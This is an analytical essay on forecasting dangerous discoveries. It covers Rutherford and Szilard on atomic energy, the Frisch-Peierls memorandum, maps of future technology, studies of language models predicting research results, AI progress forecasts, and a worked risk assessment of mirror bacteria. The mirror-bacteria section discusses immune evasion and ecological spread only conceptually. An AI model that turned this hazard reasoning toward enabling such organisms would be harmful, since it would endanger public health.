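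Rutherford is better known for a forecast that failed. In September 1933 he told the British Association that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints the report from *The Times* and defends him on the grounds that he was discussing experiments with proton beams. A proton that hit a lithium nucleus could release about 17 MeV, but at the energies available only about one in a hundred million did so. If each proton carried 0.5 MeV, the experimenters would have put in about 50 million MeV for every 17 MeV released.

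Rutherford's calculation correctly ruled out proton beams, but his remark about moonshine dismissed every way of transforming atoms, including those that used the neutron. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on such mistakes, observes that pessimists often focus on one way that something might happen, when a technology needs only one of many ways to work.

The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction cites, suggests that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also reports that Rutherford feared people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. But according to *The Power of the Atom*, he had told a newspaper as early as 1923 that he doubted anyone could control the atom to that extent, and ten years of doubt could equally have been sincere. If Jenkin is right, a council has an extra reason to ask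 experts for their calculations as well as their conclusions.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in London and was annoyed. According to The New York Review of Books, he objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. This is close to Popper's argument, and Szilard correctly used it against a verdict that there was nothing to worry about.

By his own account, Szilard was crossing a street that month when he realised that if an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, two to four, and so on. He saw that this might release energy on an industrial scale and make atomic bombs possible, but he did not know which element would do it or how to find one.

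This was a conditional hazard judgment with one missing component, which Szilard had defined by what it had to do, as Campbell Swinton did for television. Szilard had also posed a question with a short list of possible answers, because chemists knew fewer than a hundred elements and somebody could have tested them one at a time.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes that people often cite Szilard as someone who predicted nuclear weapons years in advance. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more sceptical. On the blog Restricted Data, he discusses the patent that Szilard applied for in 1934 and asked the British authorities to keep secret. The patent relies on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed, and one of its suggested reactions would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it. Szilard named uranium and thorium as candidates in an earlier draft, but he removed that claim. Wellerstein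 concludes that the patent describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that a sensible person in 1934 could have ignored it.

AI Impacts, by contrast, credits Szilard with anticipating explosives by 1934. The two accounts are compatible because Szilard understood what would follow if the right element existed, but his guesses about how to achieve it were mostly wrong. A reviewer in 1934 could have accepted the conditional warning and given very little credence to the patent's details.

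### Fission and the memorandum, 1938 to 1940

The missing discovery, nuclear fission, was nearer than anyone realised. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of its nuclei without knowing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anybody followed this up. Physicists didn't need a radically new concept to look for fission, but most of them had not asked whether it happened.

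In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. From early 1939 any physicist who read the journals could ask whether fission also released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard had already conceived of such a reaction and so, as Wellerstein says, had no catching up to do.

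Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi had the first reactor running by December 1942.

It was still unclear whether a bomb could be small enough to use. Early in 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, asked his colleague Rudolf Peierls, who had published a general theory of the smallest mass that could sustain a chain reaction. They put rough figures into the theory and got a startlingly small mass. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, describes the document they wrote as the first technical account of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials in any government. The memorandum started the British programme, which later merged with the American one.

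Their estimate of the mass was nearly eighty times too low, because they had overestimated how readily neutrons cause fission. Even so, Reed's earlier paper, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". The conclusion was still correct because it required only that an aircraft could carry the mass, and an aircraft could carry the true mass too. If the error had been a factor of ten thousand, the conclusion would have been wrong.

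By the standards of exploratory engineering, Frisch and Peierls were lucky, because their error made the bomb look easier to build than it was. A careful possibility proof errs by overestimating the difficulty. They were more cautious about the explosion, estimating it at the equivalent of 1,000 tons of dynamite. The Hiroshima bomb released about fifteen times as much energy.

They also foresaw that wind and rain would spread radioactive material, that the bomb would kill many civilians, and that the only effective answer to a German bomb would be the threat of another. They could foresee all this before anyone had isolated a gram of the right kind of uranium. In 1938 nobody could have supported the same judgments without assuming that something like fission existed.

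Frisch and Peierls asked the government to keep the memorandum secret, in case nobody in Germany had thought of the idea. A proof that something is possible may be dangerous even if it contains no instructions, because a rival can learn from it that the search is worth funding.

### Whether technology is unpredictable

Toby Ord, in the book *The Precipice*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both use Rutherford's and Fermi's remarks as evidence that experts' denials of future technologies are unreliable. They also cite Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, though the brothers themselves flew in 1903.

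In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Michael Aird agrees with much of their conclusion but finds the cases less clear than they seem. Rutherford's speech helped prompt Szilard's idea, so the forecast contributed to its own failure. Fermi's ten per cent may have been a good estimate, since things with a ten per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Wright told the story seven years later, and in 1901 he may only have been venting frustration.

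The cases are also hand-picked. Suppose eminent scientists have made 1,000 public forecasts about technology. A writer looking for failures would have 10 to choose from if 1% of the forecasts were badly wrong, and 990 if 99% were. Three would be easy to find in either case, so finding them is almost no evidence of which figure is nearer the truth.

One reader of Aird's post objected that if denying that a discovery is possible can inspire someone to make it, forecasting looks harder, not easier. Another argued that Fermi's ten per cent shows how much of the necessary information was missing in 1939. A third, Daniel Kokotajlo, reasoned that if there are only about 100 really important technologies, including aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% took almost everyone by surprise. That figure is more useful for a council worried about rare disasters, though it depends on who draws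 up the list and what counts as a surprise.

The release of nuclear energy was partly foreseen. Eddington foresaw the possibility in 1920 and Szilard foresaw the mechanism in outline in 1933, but nobody foresaw that the decisive experiment would come in December 1938. Where people were wrong, they either misjudged the timing or ruled out the danger after considering only the routes they had examined. Wright knew from birds that flight was possible, but misjudged how soon people would achieve it.

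These three cases show that a possibility can be well supported for years while respectable experts dismiss it. They don't establish that warnings are generally more reliable than denials, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest.

### A map of possible technologies

Ćirković proposes doing this kind of work for all possible technologies at once, by mapping them. His model is the "tech tree" of strategy video games, a chart of which inventions players need before they can acquire others. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and Ćirković wants us to find the fatal balls while they are still inside and leave them there. He thinks any plan for protecting civilisation should include the map, even if nobody banned anything.

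Such a map drawn in 1890 would have included uranium, because glassmakers used it to colour their wares. Nobody could have drawn a line from uranium to a weapon, since nobody yet knew of radioactivity, the atomic nucleus or the neutron. By 1934 a mapmaker who had talked to Szilard could have drawn an empty box labelled "element that multiplies neutrons", with a line from it to a bomb. In 1939 physicists could write "uranium" in the box.

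Researchers could draw much of such a map today. It could include existing technologies and what each depends on, designs that exploratory engineers can support from known physics, and placeholders for components that can be defined only by their function. It could also include some combinations of known parts, though there are far too many to check them all. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, already belong on it.

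Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments imply that a map of how research could lead to danger must leave out discoveries that nobody can yet describe, even by what they would do. It must also leave out any route to danger that depends on such a discovery. These missing routes are a more serious problem for safety because, unlike a region marked as unexplored, they can go unnoticed. In 1890, uranium looked like a well-understood material with a harmless use, and a map drawn then would have shown no gap.

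Ćirković's claim that technology "must always be mappable" is plausible for technologies that already exist. For each one, there comes a time when somebody can explain the steps that led to it. But it doesn't follow that there is any one time, such as now, when somebody can explain the steps to all of them.

He contrasts technology in this respect with highly abstract science and art, but the contrast counts against the proposal. Hahn and Strassmann were doing basic research on radioactive elements when they discovered nuclear fission, which reactors and bombs depend on. Nobody can fully map future technologies if nobody can map the science they will grow out of.

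Ćirković considers a different objection, that the task is too complex. On this view, if nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge must be weak. The history of fission is a good counterexample. In 1934 Fermi had split uranium, Noddack had suggested in print that he had, and Aston's measurements were available to anyone. The links were strong, but hardly anybody had put the evidence together. Mapping could find more cases like this, and an AI system that reads across many fields might be especially good at it.

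The specific methods he mentions are less promising. They include expert surveys, patent analysis, and ways of ranking technologies on several conflicting criteria, all of which help people compare the entries on a list. A survey of physicists in 1933 would probably have ranked atomic energy near the bottom, and Szilard's patent stayed secret until 1949.

Ćirković still puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Besides Comte's claim about the stars, he cites Orville Wright's statement that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann's view in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. He concedes that such examples do not prove that the problem can be solved. Like Comte's claim, they also count against the map, because a mapmaker would have consulted Wright and von Neumann, who had helped create the fields they misjudged.

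The sceptic can use MacIntyre's argument to meet the burden of proof against a complete map drawn today. If people will ever develop even one technology that depends on a radically new concept, that map is incomplete. The sceptic has no comparable argument against a partial map, and Ćirković is right that people should try to draw one before declaring it too hard. But anyone who argues that a project is safe because the map shows no danger there has to show why the danger would have appeared on the map.

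## What people and AI systems have managed to forecast about research

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are compatible with partial predictions of future research, but they don't establish how accurate those predictions could be. Since 2024, several teams have measured how well people and AI systems can forecast research.

Most of these teams tested language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They usually asked about papers published after a model's training data ended. In some tests the forecaster only had to choose between two answers, and in others it had to supply a whole research idea. If Popper's argument matters in practice, forecasters should do worst when they have to supply the most content.

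### Choosing between given answers

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test. The researchers took 200 abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and altered each one to report a substantially different result while still making sense. They asked 171 neuroscientists to pick out the real abstracts. They also tested 15 language models, taking each model's choice to be the version whose text it assigned the higher probability. On average, the models were right 81.4% of the time and the neuroscientists 63.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on a topic were right 66.2% of the time.

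The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract too, not just spotting clumsy edits. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. So by 2024 models could beat specialists at this sort of question, at least when somebody had already posed it and narrowed it to two possible answers.

A research council more often has to compare ideas. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its safety rules, and tested whether a language model could predict which method would win on most of a set of standard tests. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a program for searching earlier papers. It then predicted the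 winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, compared with about 52% without the training.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 of the harder pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs, a striking result because experts in the field did no better than chance. The trained system was right on 29, but a lead of seven pairs could well be luck.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a much smaller model. They showed it each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. After training, the small model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training.

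However, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the small model could have learned which kinds of method were winning at the time. Mule and colleagues also tried it on results from 2024 onwards in other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. On these results, the best of the trained versions scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. Both the period and the subject had changed, so we can't tell which change removed most of the advantage.

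A model like this for biology might help the council choose between two ways of disabling a bacterium that escapes, but somebody would have to think of both ways first.

### Producing the idea

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the abstracts of AI papers that did not exist yet. They gave the model the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers, usually two or three, that had most influenced each new paper. Another model then rated how closely each forecast matched the real abstract, from 1 to 10. For comparison, they also rated some other texts in the same way.

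| Text compared with the real abstract | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same field | 1.27 |
| One of the papers that influenced it | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o's forecast | 4.71 |
| GPT-5's forecast | 5.64 |
| GPT-5's forecast, with access to the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

Someone who simply handed in one of the influential papers would score 4.31. GPT-5 covered only about a quarter of the distance from there to a perfect score:

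(5.64 − 4.31) ÷ (10 − 4.31) ≈ 0.23.

Even this result overstates the model's forecasting ability, because nobody forecasting a real paper would know which earlier papers its authors would build on. Ajith and colleagues tested that step separately by giving systems only the authors' names and the earlier literature. For a paper with three main influences, for example, they counted how many were among the system's top three guesses. The best systems found about 7% of the main influences.

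Some forecasts still came very close. In September 2025, researchers reported that they could tell from a language model's internal activity whether a given text contained the answer to a question. A system built on GPT-5 proposed nearly the same method and similar experiments, and its proposal scored 9 out of 10. GPT-5's training data ended a year earlier, but the system could search everything published before the paper appeared. The system forecast the content of the research, but that content was a new combination of existing ideas rather than a radically new concept. The papers GPT-5 received already described how models represent true and false statements, and examined whether models can recognize when a question has no answer.

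Ajith and colleagues also used their systems to generate a year of imaginary AI papers, adding each day's papers to the literature that later ones could use. The generated papers were less varied than real papers from the same year, and grew increasingly similar to earlier generated ones.

### Broad forecasts and leaked answers

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 52 machine learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoff dates, for a total of 624 episodes. In each episode, a model used the topic's literature up to the cutoff to propose up to five ideas, without being told which papers would matter. Another model compared these ideas with papers from roughly the next four months. An episode counted as a hit if at least one idea matched a later paper closely enough.

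An episode counted as a hit if at least one of the model's five ideas matched a paper. GPT-4.1 scored a hit in 49% of episodes when it worked directly from up to 20 recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed up to 60 papers into a paragraph and worked from that. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 95% with the second method. About 55% of its individual ideas matched a paper, compared with 30% of GPT-4.1's.

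Qwen2.5-14B's ideas were also vaguer than GPT-4.1's. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was, on a scale from 0 to 12, without seeing any later papers. Qwen2.5-14B's ideas averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. Across the models in this comparison, the most general ideas matched a later paper 40.6% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the most specific ones.

Vagueness could help a forecaster because more papers fit a broad idea than a narrow one. An episode had about 313 later papers on average. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of fitting a narrow idea, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.999³¹³, or about 27%. If the idea is broad enough for each paper to have a 5 in 1,000 chance, this rises to 79%. The forecaster gains security by giving up detail, as Rescher would expect. Li and colleagues could not work out how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from vagueness.

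It is also hard to say what counts as a match. In an earlier version of the experiment, eight people judged whether ideas matched papers and agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

A model may also score well by reproducing ideas from later papers in its training data rather than forecasting them, even if researchers keep those papers out of its instructions. Li and colleagues could not rule this out. But Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model that had presumably been trained on more of the later papers, scored only 53%. In the experiment by Ajith and colleagues, models whose training data ran into the test period also did no better than GPT-5. Such leaks therefore probably don't explain most of the results.

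A question can also give away its answer, because the person who writes it usually knows what happened. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, took research questions from papers published in 2025, removed the obvious clues, and asked models to propose studies. They scored each proposal out of 100 by its similarity to the closest later paper. Before any special training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 51.3 when given only the earlier papers that had inspired a study, and 62.6 when given only the question. Adding the papers to the question raised the score only to 63.0.

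This makes the approach less promising for finding mechanisms that nobody has conceived of. A council can ask a model the questions its reviewers have thought of, but the most worrying danger may be one that nobody has asked about.

### Whether scores fall as forecasters supply more

Wang and colleagues also scored the parts of each proposal separately. Their best model got 71.4 for its hypotheses, 63.5 for its methods and 56.7 for the details of its experiments. It did worse as the task became more specific, which is what one would expect from Popper's argument.

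Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 advances from eight areas of science and wrote up to four kinds of question about each. The table gives GPT-5.4's results for advances that came after its training data ended.

| What GPT-5.4 had to supply | Result | For comparison |
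|---|---|---|
| The method, chosen from four | 79.2% right | 25% by guessing |
| The method, in its own words | 3.3 out of 10 for matching the real method | 10 for a full match |
| Yes or no: will this happen by a given date? | 49.1% right | 57% by always answering no |
| The month | Typically 6.5 months late | |

GPT-5.4 was good at recognising the right method but poor at producing it. It also did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions, whose answers contain the least information, so the amount of content a forecaster must supply cannot fully explain its performance.

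One question shows what may have gone wrong. GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effect of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their side effects on breathing and the heart. It answered no, because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date, and yes to an altered, less specific version. Both answers were wrong. The reasoning was sensible, but Wu and colleagues had taken the detailed claim from a real paper, information that GPT-5.4 did not have.

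The late dates may have a similar cause. Wu and colleagues included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster rightly expects ten similar discoveries to arrive at various times over the next five years. Only the ones that arrive in the first few months will be in the test, and the forecast will look too late for nearly all of them.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. The people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, so the outcomes seem to have been at least partly predictable. But the people answered after the events, and some may have partly remembered the answers, although they were told to skip anything they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, so the comparison does not show that people would beat current ones.

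Producing a method is harder than recognising one, for ordinary reasons. Someone guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, but will almost never write a correct description by luck. Many problems also have several good solutions, and a proposal scores badly if researchers published a different one. Wu and colleagues found that models' proposals scored higher for whether they could work (4.8 to 6.0 out of 10) than for whether they matched what researchers did.

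None of these reasons involves a radically new concept, so the results are weak evidence for MacIntyre's argument. A multiple-choice test cannot include such a concept without revealing it, because someone has to write it as one of the options. To test the argument, researchers would have to check whether models do much worse on papers that introduced a new concept than on other papers.

### Forecasting only the pace

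A forecaster can predict how fast a field will move without describing any discovery. AI is a useful test case because many people have made numerical forecasts about it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of results.

In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had expected it to reach 97% in 2030.

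People also underestimated progress on other measures. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers did better than superforecasters overall but still underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and only slightly.

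The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and Anthropic has since used AI to prove a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is another. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. As with Fermi's ten per cent, a single forecast of 7% is not necessarily bad because the event happened, but Todd's other clear misses were also forecasts of slower progress than actually occurred.

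Forecasters in one survey came close to predicting AI's score on the FrontierMath benchmark at the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points.

These forecasters could extend a trend without knowing what would drive it, but they had to choose which trend to extend. Epoch AI gives the best FrontierMath score before 2025 as 2%, or 24% after the release of OpenAI's o3 model. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Because percentages cannot go above 100, it is better to extend the trend using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 2% means odds of about 0.02 and 40.7% means odds of about 0.69, so the odds had grown 34-fold in a year. At that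 rate they would grow 14-fold in the next nine months, to 9.6, which is a score of 91%, close to the 94% that AI actually reached. The same method starting from 24% would have given only 55%.

The right trend is easy to pick in hindsight. Todd's early forecasts were often about halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024, because nobody could be sure at the time that the faster one would last.

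Simple trends can also be a poor way to predict which topics researchers will turn to next. Ajith and colleagues tried to predict how the share of papers on each of 202 AI topics would change. Extending the past trend explained only 15% of the variation between topics, and the best of their simple methods explained 17%.

Todd's figures show that relying on a distant forecast date can leave the council little time to prepare. If it had relied on the researchers' median of 2054, it would have expected 30 years to prepare and had less than two. The figures do not show that experts always expect discoveries too late. The forecasts all concerned one field over the same 18 months, so when AI moved faster than expected, most of them were wrong together.

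### Whether AI timelines are possible at all

Some people think long-range forecasts of AI are unreasonable, however well the short-range ones turn out. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Masrani's reason is that forecasts about AI, unlike those about the climate, rest on trends rather than laws.

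Masrani was replying to Max Daniel, who had pointed out that climate forecasters extend social trends too. Daniel also thought we can't avoid estimating uncertain things, because knowing the temperature in 2100 isn't much use if an AI system kills everyone in 2050.

Daniel added that people have a terrible record of planning around apparently predictable short-term developments, and cited two warnings about overpopulation and scarcity, *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*. Masrani answered that these books failed because they treated trends as laws. A parent would make the same mistake by predicting that a child who was one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two would be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

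This is a good warning against extending a trend too far, but it doesn't make AI forecasts different in kind. Masrani accepts extending trends, though not arbitrarily far, and Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 looked only 16 months ahead. Masrani also uses the example of the climate and concludes, drawing on the statistician Nate Silver, that climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead are basically meaningless because forecasters lack the information they would need. If that is right, physical laws have not given climate forecasters the long-range success that AI forecasters are supposed to lack.

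One could make a stronger case that it is impossible in principle to forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. Building AGI may take discoveries that nobody has made yet. Nobody can predict what those discoveries will be, so nobody can say when they will all have been made.

The last step doesn't follow, because the people who forecast 40% on FrontierMath did not have to know which new methods would produce that score. They only needed a measure of what AI could do and some evidence of how fast it was improving. AGI is harder to measure than performance on a test, and people disagree about its definition, but they can still define it by what it does, as Campbell Swinton did with the missing part of television. A forecaster can also give a probability for each decade instead of a single date.

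Still, the argument is a good reason to make those credences less confident. If some of the steps to AGI depend on concepts that nobody has yet, forecasters can't estimate each step and add them up, as an engineer can for a bridge when every remaining step is known, so they have to rely on past rates of progress, which may change. The surveyed researchers' forecast for mathematics was about 28 years too late, and a forecast about something else could equally be too early.

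### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that comes much closer to what Popper and MacIntyre had in mind. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The model could draw on a lot of relevant physics and mathematics. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and begun to connect gravity with acceleration in 1907. Mathematicians had developed tools for describing curved spaces, and astronomers knew of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. But physicists did not yet have the central idea, that matter and energy curve spacetime.

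The researchers would have to keep every later text out of the training data, including modern footnotes in old books, and word their instructions carefully. Asking whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time would give away most of the answer, and Wang and colleagues' results show how much even a seemingly neutral question can help. Asking only what was wrong with the physics of 1911 would be a harder test. The model would also have to pick out general relativity as the best theory, because listing it among a thousand others would hardly count as success.

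The model's success would show that an AI system can discover something that depends on a concept nobody gave it. Failure would show much less, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train modern models.

But success would not show that the model could foresee a discovery without making it. Once it had written down the equations of general relativity, it would have the theory, so Popper would say it had discovered the theory rather than predicted it. To show foresight without discovery, the model would have to produce a true and specific claim about the theory while still unable to formulate the theory itself.

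In 1911 Einstein predicted from his early ideas about gravity that starlight would bend as it passed the Sun, and calculated by how much. He was right that it would bend, but his figure was about half the correct one because he had not yet developed general relativity.

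## A worked assessment: mirror bacteria

In 1911 Einstein made a specific claim about starlight before he had the theory behind it. Biologists are making similar claims about mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. Living things mostly use only one form of each. Their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars, and their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

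In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that the bacteria would probably escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as most of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that the danger isn't real. They wanted most research on mirror molecules to continue, since these may make good drugs.

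Most of the group were sceptical at first, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. Self-interest is therefore an unlikely explanation for the warning, though this is not evidence about the biology.

People had seen the danger much earlier. A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in slides on the US National Academies website, stated that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". But *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church and Ed Regis's book *Regenesis* enthusiastically presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church later signed the warning. Both views start from the idea that mirror organisms would interact poorly with the rest of life. The enthusiasts concluded that mirror organisms could do no harm, while the 2024 group worried that nothing would stop them from growing.

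At least one real funder has faced the same decision as the council. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million, for work towards designing, building and safely using mirror cells. By then, the concepts needed to question those grants had been in print for 27 years.

The warning combines five claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

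### Whether such life is possible

The first claim is that a mirror bacterium could exist. Ordinary bacteria provide most of the possibility proof this claim needs. Known chemistry gives no reason why a complete mirror-image copy of a working bacterium, given mirror-image food, would work any less well than the original. Chemists have also made and studied mirror-image DNA and proteins for decades.

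The weak nuclear force does distinguish left from right, but its effect on a molecule's energy is far less than a trillionth of the energy of ordinary heat, so it shouldn't matter to a cell. To overturn the claim, physicists would have to find a much larger difference between left and right.

Showing that mirror bacteria could exist does not show that anyone could make them. Zhu (2025), a biologist who works on mirror-image molecules, points out that a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has fully described. No laboratory has assembled even an ordinary living, self-replicating cell from separate parts. If assembling one proves too difficult, the warning will be about something that is possible but never happens.

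### Whether immune systems would fail

The second claim is that if a mirror bacterium got into the body, the immune system would largely fail to stop it. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, as a right-hand glove fits a right hand. Other cells then cut the invader's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps the body produce antibodies. A mirror bacterium could disrupt each of these steps. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

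Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare the likely result to two inherited disorders. In one, many of the receptors that detect bacteria cannot signal; in the other, cells cannot properly display pieces of protein. Both cause severe infections from early in life, and at least 40% of patients die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to disable more defences than either disorder does, though they admit the comparison is imperfect.

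Critics think this understates the body's defences. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports the chemist David Perrin's objection that the warning exaggerated the danger and underplayed both immune defences and existing drugs. According to sceptical slides from a National Academies workshop, some of the body's natural antibiotics work by electric charge, which has no handedness. A mirror bacterium would also be a poor pathogen, according to the slides, because the tools that ordinary pathogens use against their hosts would not work in mirror form.

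Some direct evidence supports the critics. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that some ordinary bacteria have coats made of right-handed amino acids, and that people's immune systems can produce antibodies against them. But Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that this kind of response would be enough on its own.

Biologists know whether many of the body's individual defences would work against mirror bacteria, but not how the remaining ones would work together. Suppose the body has four defences and a mirror bacterium disables three. If the defences work independently, the fourth can still kill some of the bacteria. If the fourth needs a signal from the other three, it will do nothing. Another set of National Academies slides associates partial evasion with chronic infection and complete evasion with fatal sepsis, so defences that "largely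 fail" could lead to very different outcomes.

The claim would be doubtful if researchers found a defence that recognises mirror molecules and can set off a full immune response by itself. They can look for one by testing harmless mirror molecules on immune cells, without making a mirror bacterium, so whether such a defence exists is a posed question. Present evidence suggests that immune defences would fail seriously, but not necessarily completely.

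### Whether they could feed and spread

A population of bacteria grows if its members divide faster than they die. Mirror bacteria would probably divide slowly in nature, because much of the available food would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Cooper and Sweere report that soil, fresh water and animal tissues contain enough of them to support growth. Mirror bacteria would also die at a lower rate than ordinary bacteria. Viruses, which kill more bacteria than anything else does, could not reproduce in a mirror cell because the cell could not read their genes.

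Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond divide at a rate of 1.0 per day. They die at a rate of 0.3 from causes such as heat, which affect mirror bacteria equally, and at a rate of 0.7 from viruses and predators, which do not affect mirror bacteria at all. The ordinary population is stable. If mirror bacteria divide only half as fast, their growth rate is

0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 per day,

so they double about every three and a half days until something else limits them. But if all the deaths come from causes that affect both kinds equally, the rate is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 per day, and the mirror bacteria die out.

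The main published dispute is about which of these cases is more realistic. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues concluded from mathematical models that mirror organisms were highly unlikely to establish themselves widely, because they would have too little suitable food and too many competitors. In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (2026), Agashe, Binder and colleagues replied that this conclusion relied on models in which handedness made no difference to the death rate. When the same models included a predator that ate only natural bacteria, mirror bacteria could invade.

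Pla-Mauri and colleagues had treated that result as a special case that applied mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually powerful predators. Agashe and colleagues answered that viruses, predators and rival microbes often cause most bacterial deaths in surface water, living soil and animal bodies. Their reply seems stronger insofar as biologists have measured these causes of death, though several of those who wrote it also signed the original warning. It shows that invasion is plausible in many places, but not that any particular mirror bacterium would succeed.

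Predators might also adapt. The forum post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* argues that a predator could live at first on a mirror bacterium's fats, which mostly have no handedness, while it evolved ways to digest the rest. Some natural bacteria can already digest mirror-image glucose. Cooper and Sweere accept that this could happen, but point out that natural selection would hardly favour such predators until mirror bacteria were common. By then much of the damage might have happened.

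For particle colliders, physicists could point to similar collisions that cosmic rays had already caused in nature. Nobody can point to a natural precedent for mirror bacteria, because evolution changes organisms step by step and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. Pla-Mauri and colleagues treat the apparent absence of mirror life as evidence that it could not survive on Earth, but it may be absent because it never arose.

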